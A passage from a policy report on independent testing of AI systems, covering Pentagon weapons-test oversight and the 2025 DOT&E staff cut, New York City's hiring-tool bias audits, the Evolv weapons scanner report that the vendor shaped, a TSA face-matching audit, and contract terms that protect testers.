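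**Updates.** If a field test takes six months and the vendor updates its software every two weeks, thirteen updates could arrive before the test ends. Testers can check a new version of street-camera software by replaying recordings, but this is less useful for a weapon. A new version may turn a drone left where the old one turned right, and the recording will not contain what the drone would have seen on the left. The testers then need a simulator or new flights. They can use a simulator to choose which flights to repeat, but section 4171 does not let them replace all the flights with simulation. The directive requires new testing when a change, including one caused by machine learning, alters how an autonomous weapon operates. Such a change can make a tested weapon less reliable, as the Army's change of gunpowder did with the M16.

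**Operators.** A person who approves each attack is a safeguard only if that person notices the software's mistakes. Suppose that, in an exercise, a program marks 200 vehicles as hostile, and 20 of them are civilian. With a minute to examine each vehicle, the operators wrongly approve attacks on 4 of the 20. At a wartime pace of ten seconds each, they wrongly approve 12. The software is 90% correct in both cases, but the unit attacks three times as many civilian vehicles. Testers therefore have to reproduce the workload as well as the terrain. They should also count how many real targets the operators reject, because soldiers who distrust a good system will get little use out of it.

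An enemy will study an AI system and look for inputs that its developers never considered. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to work against opponents who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a detection system on Marines walking around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the system undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The test showed that the system had learned to recognise people walking rather than people in general, although eight Marines were too few to measure an error rate. An operational test should let the opposing team watch the system and change its tactics between runs.

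The directive covers some weapons that section 4171 leaves out. It requires realistic testing whatever the programme costs, and most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and before use. But it does not put the Director in charge of the test, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A program that only recommends targets to an officer is probably not an autonomous weapon under the directive, and it probably also avoids the production rule if the department buys it as software. The operators' workload matters most for such a program, but no statute guarantees that an independent tester will measure the workload's effect.

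### The 2025 cut

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to keep only 30 civilian and 15 military posts. The order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

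*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) reported a further motive. Sources said the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, had at least partly triggered the decision. If so, the official reason fits poorly, because section 4171 expressly covers elements of the ballistic missile defence system, and overseeing their testing is one of the office's statutory functions.

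The audit that GAO published in June 2026 gives the number of authorised civilian posts:

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

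Counts of the earlier staff vary. The Office of Senator Warren, also citing GAO, gives 126 civilian posts, while Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 people, 82 of them civilians.

The oversight list shrank as well, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. By GAO's figures, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three to nearly six, then fell to about four when the office regained some posts. These ratios understate the change in workload because the office had also lost its contractors. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, had managed the office's test data, and the end of its support disrupted access to the data for about two months.

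Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, have led the objections in Congress to the cut to the Pentagon's test office. In October 2025 they warned that it endangered oversight of about $74.5 billion in spending, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). In August 2026 they wrote that the department had still not produced any analysis to justify the cut.

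GAO found that the office had streamlined some of its work but had less capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know well, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. The staff have an interest in saying this, since their office has just lost most of its workforce, and GAO's summary does not name a weapon that failed as a result. But such a cut would also reduce the evidence of faults, because a fault that nobody documents before a weapon enters service may first be discovered in combat.

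### Missing reports and new legislation

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. According to POGO, the department called this a proactive measure to strengthen operational security. POGO found that the files were still on the site in mid-August and republished the links. Security can justify withholding details of a weapon's weaknesses, but these were the unclassified versions, and adversaries had already had years to download them. POGO argues that the removal appears to break federal law, which requires an unclassified annual report to Congress and public access to such reports.

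Congress had already responded to the staff cut in its defence act of December 2025. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the Secretary must now request a budget "sufficient" for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. Until 30 September 2027, the Secretary may not reduce seven specialised test programmes, including one on cyber attacks, without sending Congress a plan and waiting thirty days. The act did not restore the lost posts or set a minimum number of staff, and the Secretary makes the initial judgement of how much money is sufficient.

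The next defence bill, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), may go further. Its final text, dated 8 December 2026, has sections on Deputy Directors, the availability of annual reports and a repository for test data. These sections correspond to three of the complaints about the reorganisation, which had abolished the senior deputy posts. Another section would revise the alternative test pathway for faster programmes. The bill was not yet law when the text was published.

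### Delay and early warning

Developers have long complained that independent testers delay their programs. In a 1997 audit quoted by the National Research Council, developers blamed delays and expense on "overzealous testers". In one prominent case of delay, the Pentagon had planned to approve full production of the F-35 fighter in 2019, but the required operational test included missions in a simulator that was not ready until 2023. Approval came in March 2024.

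However, most of this delay came from building the simulator, and it did not keep the aircraft from the pilots, so the case is a poor example of testers blocking a useful weapon. By the time of the approval, the manufacturer had delivered nearly a thousand F-35s under "low-rate" production, which shows how little the production rule can restrain a programme that both the department and Congress want to continue.

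The Predator drone supports the developers' argument better. In October 2001, DOT&E reported that the Predator was neither operationally effective nor suitable, partly because it performed poorly in rain and ice. That same month, the United States began using armed Predators in Afghanistan, and the Air Force eventually bought more than 200. Bad weather did bring down aircraft, but commanders valued a drone that could watch a road for many hours on a clear day, and they would have lost a great deal by waiting for one that could also fly in freezing rain. A system can fail a test against a long list of requirements and still be much better than having none.

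In 1985 the Army tested the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun in simulated combat, and the new office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) assessed the results. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the gun that August because it was only marginally better than existing weapons. The department had already spent about $1.8 billion on it, and finishing the programme would have cost about $3 billion more. Even before adjusting for inflation, that $3 billion equals ten years of the savings that Hegseth expected from cutting DOT&E.

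For AI systems, the Predator is the more useful guide to reporting, because a commander can use a system within its limits if the report states where it works and where it fails instead of giving a single verdict. The Sergeant York is more useful on timing, because testers who join a programme early can find faults while they are still cheap to fix. In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for most of its weapons spending largely failed to bring testers in early, and made thirteen recommendations. According to the Office of Senator Warren, the department had not addressed any of them as of August 2026.

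## Choosing the tester and protecting independence

A tester that owns no shares in the vendor may still depend on it for data, permission to publish or next year's contract. Calling a tester "independent" therefore means little unless the buyer knows the terms of the work. New York City has tried to write such terms into law for audits of hiring software. The best-documented case of a vendor shaping a test report, which no law governed, concerns a weapons scanner made by the US company Evolv.

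### Six questions about a test

1. Who selects the tester? A vendor with a free choice can look for a lenient one.
2. Who pays? A tester that hopes for repeat work may soften an unwelcome result.
3. Who sets the conditions? An honest tester can still get a flattering result at noon on an empty street.
4. Who supplies the data and the access? The supplier can leave out the difficult cases.
5. Who may edit or withhold the report?
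6. Who profits from a pass? The vendor does, but so does an official who has already announced the purchase.

Control over selection and publication can defeat a series of honest tests. Suppose that a poor system has a 20% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the vendor hires five laboratories and publishes only the best result, the chance that it will have at least one pass to show is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

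None of the five laboratories has done anything wrong. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the term "opinion-shop" for companies that look for lenient auditors, and warns that well-resourced companies can also choose which auditors get privileged access. Requiring vendors to disclose every test they have commissioned would remove much of the benefit of looking for a lenient auditor. European device makers already have to declare applications that another notified body refused.

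Conflicts of interest over payment are harder to remove, because someone has to pay the tester. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends that audit firms avoid relying on one client for much of their revenue and keep audits separate from consulting. It concedes that these measures are not enough, since an auditor may still believe that future work depends on favourable findings. Some evidence supports the concern about consulting. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites research finding that financial auditors tended to produce lower-quality audits when their clients were willing to buy other services from them.

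A long relationship has advantages too, because a tester who has worked with a system for years knows where to look for faults. A police force could keep the same laboratory but change the lead tester every three years, and have the outgoing tester hand over the recordings and notes.

A conflict of interest is not evidence that anyone changed a result. The founder of IDx had a clear conflict when he helped design the trial of his company's eye-screening software, but an outside contractor held the results until they were final. To show influence, a critic needs evidence such as a draft with deleted findings or an email asking for an easier test.

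The pressure can also come from the deployer. A police chief who has promised the public a camera scheme may want a short test as much as the vendor does. A contract that stops the vendor from editing the report will not help if the police force withholds or ignores it.

### What each arrangement offers

**The vendor tests.** This is quick, but as evidence for a buyer the result is weak unless somebody else can repeat the test.

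An outside tester still needs the vendor's help to set the system up correctly. The vendor can give this help without controlling the result if the parties follow a fixed order:

1. The vendor installs the system, or checks the deployer's installation, with the same staff time and settings that ordinary customers get.
2. It confirms in writing that the system is ready, and names the software version and threshold.
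3. The tester locks the settings and cuts off the vendor's remote access.
4. If something breaks, the vendor may repair it while the tester watches. The tester records the repair and counts the lost time against the system.
5. The vendor gets the draft report for two weeks to point out factual errors. The tester decides what to change, and publishes the vendor's comments with its own replies.

Vendors often blame a bad result on the installation, and the written confirmation prevents that argument. The US weapons statute similarly limits contractors' role in a test to the work they would do in combat.

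**The deployer** can test the system at the real site with real users, but its interests change over time. A hospital that has not yet signed a contract has good reason to look for faults, but once it has paid, its managers may prefer to defend their decision. The deployer should therefore test before signing, or at least before making the final payment.

Laboratories charge a fee for testing, and the client who pays it usually decides whether to publish the result. The result of a paid test can still be unfavourable. Essex Police, for example, commissioned the Cambridge test that found its cameras missed about half the people on the watchlist.

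Sometimes the vendor also helps design the audit. *Outsider Oversight* describes a "cooperative audit" of Pymetrics, a maker of hiring software, in which the company helped frame the auditors' questions. Vendors may give better access in return for such a role, but the auditors may then never ask the question that would embarrass the vendor most.

When **a public body** does the testing, it can publish results for competing systems side by side, but it depends on ministers or legislators for its budget. The Pentagon's testing office lost most of its civilian staff within weeks.

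**Outsiders test without being asked to.** Journalists and researchers can ask questions that neither the buyer nor the vendor wants to ask. But they often have to work with small samples and guess at the settings, and they may have their own reasons to want a dramatic result. Washington and Colorado require vendors to provide interfaces that help these testers, but only with testing the software.

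For a system that can lead to an arrest or a search, the best of these arrangements is for a regulator to assign the laboratory and pay it from a levy on vendors. Vendors still bear the cost, but they cannot reward a favourable laboratory with more work. A levy is too cumbersome for a single shop's camera, where a fixed fee and a right to publish would give most of the same protection.

### New York City's rule on independent auditors

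New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers from screening applicants or employees with an automated tool unless the tool has had a "bias audit" within the past year. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

The law defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Under the city's rules, auditors are not independent if any of these applies:

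- They are or were involved in using, developing or distributing the tool.
- During the audit, they have an employment relationship with the vendor, or with an employer that wants to use the tool.
- During the audit, they have a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in the vendor or such an employer.

This is more precise than Washington's face recognition law, which allows "independent" tests without defining the word. But the limits on jobs and investments apply only during the audit, so someone who never worked on the tool could leave the vendor and start auditing it days later. The rules do not limit how many years the same auditor may serve or expressly forbid the auditor from selling the employer other services.

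The European Union's Digital Services Act sets stricter rules for the yearly audits it requires of the largest online platforms. It bars auditors from selling related services to the platform in the year before or after the audit, limits them to ten consecutive years of auditing it, and forbids fees that depend on the result. Even so, *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) expresses doubt that a large accounting firm would readily publish a negative report about a platform whose finances it also audits.

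In New York, the audited side also keeps control of most of the process. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), there is no list of approved auditors, and a vendor may commission the audit of its own tool and coordinate the data collection. The employer must still make sure that an audit took place and publish a summary. The law does not require any particular action after a bad result, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

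### Data from actual hiring

An auditor in New York normally has to use "historical data", meaning records from employers' real use of the tool, so the audit is closer to a field test than a laboratory test. It measures which candidates get through, but not whether the tool picks people who do the job well.

The central figure is the impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share of the most selected group. In the city's worked example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants:

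(170 ÷ 390) ÷ (412 ÷ 797) ≈ 0.84

A gap of this size would seldom arise by chance (*z* ≈ 2.6), but it would still pass the rule of thumb that US employment regulators use, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 has no pass mark.

When applicants in the example are split by both sex and ethnicity, the only group with a ratio below 0.8 is the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected seven of them, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because the group makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave it out of the ratio calculations, but must still publish its numbers and justify the exclusion.

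Employers may pool their data, which helps small companies but can hide a problem at one of them. The employers do not even have to be hiring for the same kind of job. Suppose that a bank and a warehouse chain use the same tool:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Warehouse chain | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
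| Pooled | 540 of 1,100 | 520 of 1,100 | 0.96 |

The bank could lawfully publish the pooled figure as long as it had given the auditor its own records. A better rule would require a separate figure for each employer with enough data.

The rules make exceptions for tools with little history. *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, in the online archive of AI laws AGORA, lets an employer that has never used a tool rely on other employers' records or on test data. Test data are acceptable until there are enough real records for a "statistically significant" audit, and the auditor decides how many are enough. For test data, the department requires only an explanation of their source. An employer may therefore use a tool on its first applicants before anyone has tested it on people like them.

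Auditors may also leave out some years or regions if they explain why. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. This discretion gives an auditor who wants to please a client many ways to influence the result.

### Few published audits and weak enforcement

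For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, concludes in its summary, *New Research*, that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use these documents.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the rules, this means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score and the interview equal weight needs no audit. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition, and outsiders can't tell from a website without an audit whether the employer is exempt or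 in breach.

The city could have investigated, but it rarely did. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the main findings. The Comptroller's staff called the system "ineffective". When they phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. That department checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

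Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that some of the 17 concerned the auditors' independence. Their firm sells these audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement. The helpline told one test caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Both reviews started from companies that researchers had already found to have published an audit, so neither could show how many employers had failed to publish a required one.

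The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It would not commit to researching why so few people complain, looking for violations no one has complained about, or fully investigating the potential problems the Comptroller's staff had found. Only two complaints arrived in the period under review, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), so enforcement that relies on complaints will find very few violations.

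The audit duty has not changed since. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) described it as still in force in August 2026. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the rules for employers. In May 2026, City Council member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office that would take complaints and recommend enforcement. Connecticut's law on hiring software, in effect from October 2027, requires notices to applicants instead of the audits New York requires.

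New York failed mostly in enforcement and scope. The Comptroller found evidence that some auditors may not have met the city's definition, but did not show that a vendor had persuaded an auditor to change a number.

### The Evolv weapons scanner

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from phones and keys, so that crowds can enter a stadium or school without emptying their pockets. The company agreed to have them tested by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, although no statute required a field test. NCS4 runs "operational exercises" at real public events and has outside experts rate the results.

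NCS4 produced two reports. According to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*, the scanner scored 2.84 out of 3 in the public report but 1.3 out of 3 for large knives in the private one, having missed them on 42% of 24 walks. With so few walks, the true miss rate could be between about 22% and 63%, but even 22% would matter to a school. The evaluators recommended "full transparency to potential customers".

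The research firm IPVM obtained both reports and more than a thousand pages of related documents, partly through a freedom of information request. It shows how averaging hid the result. The public report combined eight ratings for detecting metal weapons into one score of 2.7. If one of the eight was 1.3, the other seven must have averaged about 2.9:

(8 × 2.7 − 1.3) ÷ 7 ≈ 2.9

The overall score also gave knife detection the same weight as whether a tablet showed a red icon when it lost its connection.

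The documents show that an Evolv employee used "track changes" to delete the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected", the reference to the 1.3 score, and a statement that the system could not detect every knife. A warning that laptops and similar objects "will" cause false alerts was changed to say that they "may". NCS4 also confirmed that its evaluators rate vendors on criteria that the vendor has approved. These criteria set no minimum detection rate for knives.

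Evolv told IPVM that commenting on a draft was standard practice, that it had never asked for a change to a score, and that NCS4 had judged each comment on its merits. NCS4 said it "did not allow Evolv to directly edit the report" and that the evaluators had to approve any change to their remarks. Neither organisation disputed the low knife score.

IPVM accuses the two of collusion, but the documents don't require that conclusion. IPVM is also a party to the dispute, since Evolv had earlier refused to let it test the scanner. There is no evidence that anybody altered a score. The record does show that Evolv approved the criteria and proposed deleting the worst findings, and that those findings were missing from the public version. Evolv therefore influenced the report, even if every rating was honest.

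Evolv defended the secrecy by saying that a detailed report would give attackers "a blueprint". The argument has some force, and the BBC also withheld the types of knife that the scanner missed. But a school can learn that a scanner often misses knives without anyone publishing which types. Evolv offered the private report to customers and prospective customers who signed a confidentiality agreement, so it controlled access to the evidence against its own product. NCS4 could have sent the full report directly to any venue that proved its identity.

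Evolv also publicised the report as validation by a "fully independent third party", although NCS4 describes its reports as "not research output or a validation of capabilities". Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that Evolv later reworded a separate claim about tests in Britain.

On Halloween 2022, a student at a school in Utica, New York, stabbed another with a knife that had got past Evolv's scanners, according to BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. The school's system had cost $3.7 million. In November 2024 the FTC took action against Evolv, alleging that it had deceived customers by claiming that the scanner would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. The settlement bars the company from making unsupported claims about what its products can detect, and it allowed some schools to cancel their contracts. The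 case concerned advertising and did not determine whether Evolv's part in the NCS4 report was improper.

### Who can see the results: the TSA audit

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses face matching at US airports to compare travellers with their identity documents. On 15 September 2026, the inspector general of its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, published a summary of an audit of the technology (OIG-26-27). The public can read about only one of the audit's two subjects in any detail.

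The published part concerns the vendor's access to data. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the company that supplies the checkpoint kiosks could extract images of passports and driving licences without the TSA's knowledge. *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), a highly critical blog post, adds that this happened during troubleshooting and software improvements. The TSA had no policy on such access, no log of what left the system and no way to confirm that the vendor had deleted it. The agency accepted all three recommendations on this subject.

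An earlier pilot of face recognition at the border had a similar fault. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) found that a subcontractor had copied travellers' images to its own network without permission. Unlogged access could give a vendor the images that a later test will use, although neither case shows that a vendor influenced a test.

The secret part concerns whether the technology works. The inspector general's staff ran covert tests at checkpoints to see whether it detected false documents and people of interest. According to Bureaucracy Times, this work led to three findings and six recommendations, one of which the TSA rejected. The details are classified. *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding* (Cope and Ladun, 2026) quotes the summary's reference to a "significant weakness", but that phrase refers to the protection of passengers' privacy, not the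 technology's accuracy.

Accuracy figures for the TSA come instead from tests that the department ran itself with volunteers and published in January 2025. Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that the system was more than 99% accurate overall. Black volunteers had the lowest success rate, at 98%. These results show how well the system matched volunteers to their documents, but not how often it would stop somebody with a forged one, which the covert tests examined.

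The inspector general is independent in most important respects. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2025) chose its own projects and treated a senator's request for a review as one consideration among several. The TSA did not select the testers or design the covert tests. The weak point is classification, which stops outsiders from judging whether the agency had a good reason to reject a recommendation.

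Secrecy can also delay fixes to the problems a test finds. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a separate, earlier audit of TSA screening. The department that deploys the screening system restricted a key finding to 13 people across the government, with no vendor involved. Nearly five months after the audit report, the TSA had still not sent its required response.

Methods for getting past a checkpoint should stay secret. The department could still publish whether the system met a pass mark set before the test, and let security-cleared staff of the congressional committees read the rest. In a staff report of May 2025, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, had already recommended independent public audits of the programme.

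### Contract terms and warning signs

Where no law protects the tester, the buyer can provide much of the protection through separate contracts with the vendor and the tester. The terms below suit a police force, hospital or shop that plans to buy a system and have it tested at its own site.

| Question | Contract term | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The buyer or a regulator picks the tester; the vendor discloses every field test of the product in the past three years | The vendor offers one report and will not say whether there are others |
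| Payment | A fixed fee, with nothing that depends on the result; the tester sells neither side other services for a year before and after | The tester also resells or installs the product |
| Conditions | The tester writes the plan and the pass mark, and dates both before the first session | The criteria have no numbers, or change after the test |
| Setup | The vendor confirms in writing that the system is ready, then loses remote access | The vendor's engineers adjust settings between sessions |
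| Data | The tester collects its own data or samples from complete records; the system logs every export, and the vendor deletes its copies | The vendor chooses the cases, or has already seen them |
| Report | The vendor has two weeks to point out factual errors; the tester publishes the comments and decides what to change | The public version gives only an average, and the full one requires the vendor's permission |
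| Publication | The tester may publish 60 days after the test, leaving out only specific details that would help an attacker | The buyer can withhold the whole report without giving a reason |
| Failure | The buyer may cancel without a penalty if the system misses the pass mark | The full price is due before the test |
| Updates | The vendor announces changes, and the tester may repeat the test | The report does not name the software version |

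A warning sign does not prove misconduct, but it is a reason to ask for documents. For example, if the public report gives only an average, the buyer can ask for the score in each category, the first draft and a list of the changes made to it, all of which an honest tester can send within a day.

The publication clause protects the tester from the buyer as well as the vendor. Buyers may resist it because a bad result could embarrass them after they have announced the system. A police force or hospital gives up much less by accepting the clause before the test, when nobody knows the result, than by accepting it afterwards.

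A large vendor may refuse small buyers most of these terms. Buyers that want the same product, such as several police forces or hospitals, can then negotiate together and share the cost of one tester. If they still can't get every term, they should hold out for the right to publish and the right to cancel. Without these, a buyer may be unable to tell anyone about a failure or stop paying for the product. If a buyer has both rights but chose poor test conditions, it can correct this by testing again.
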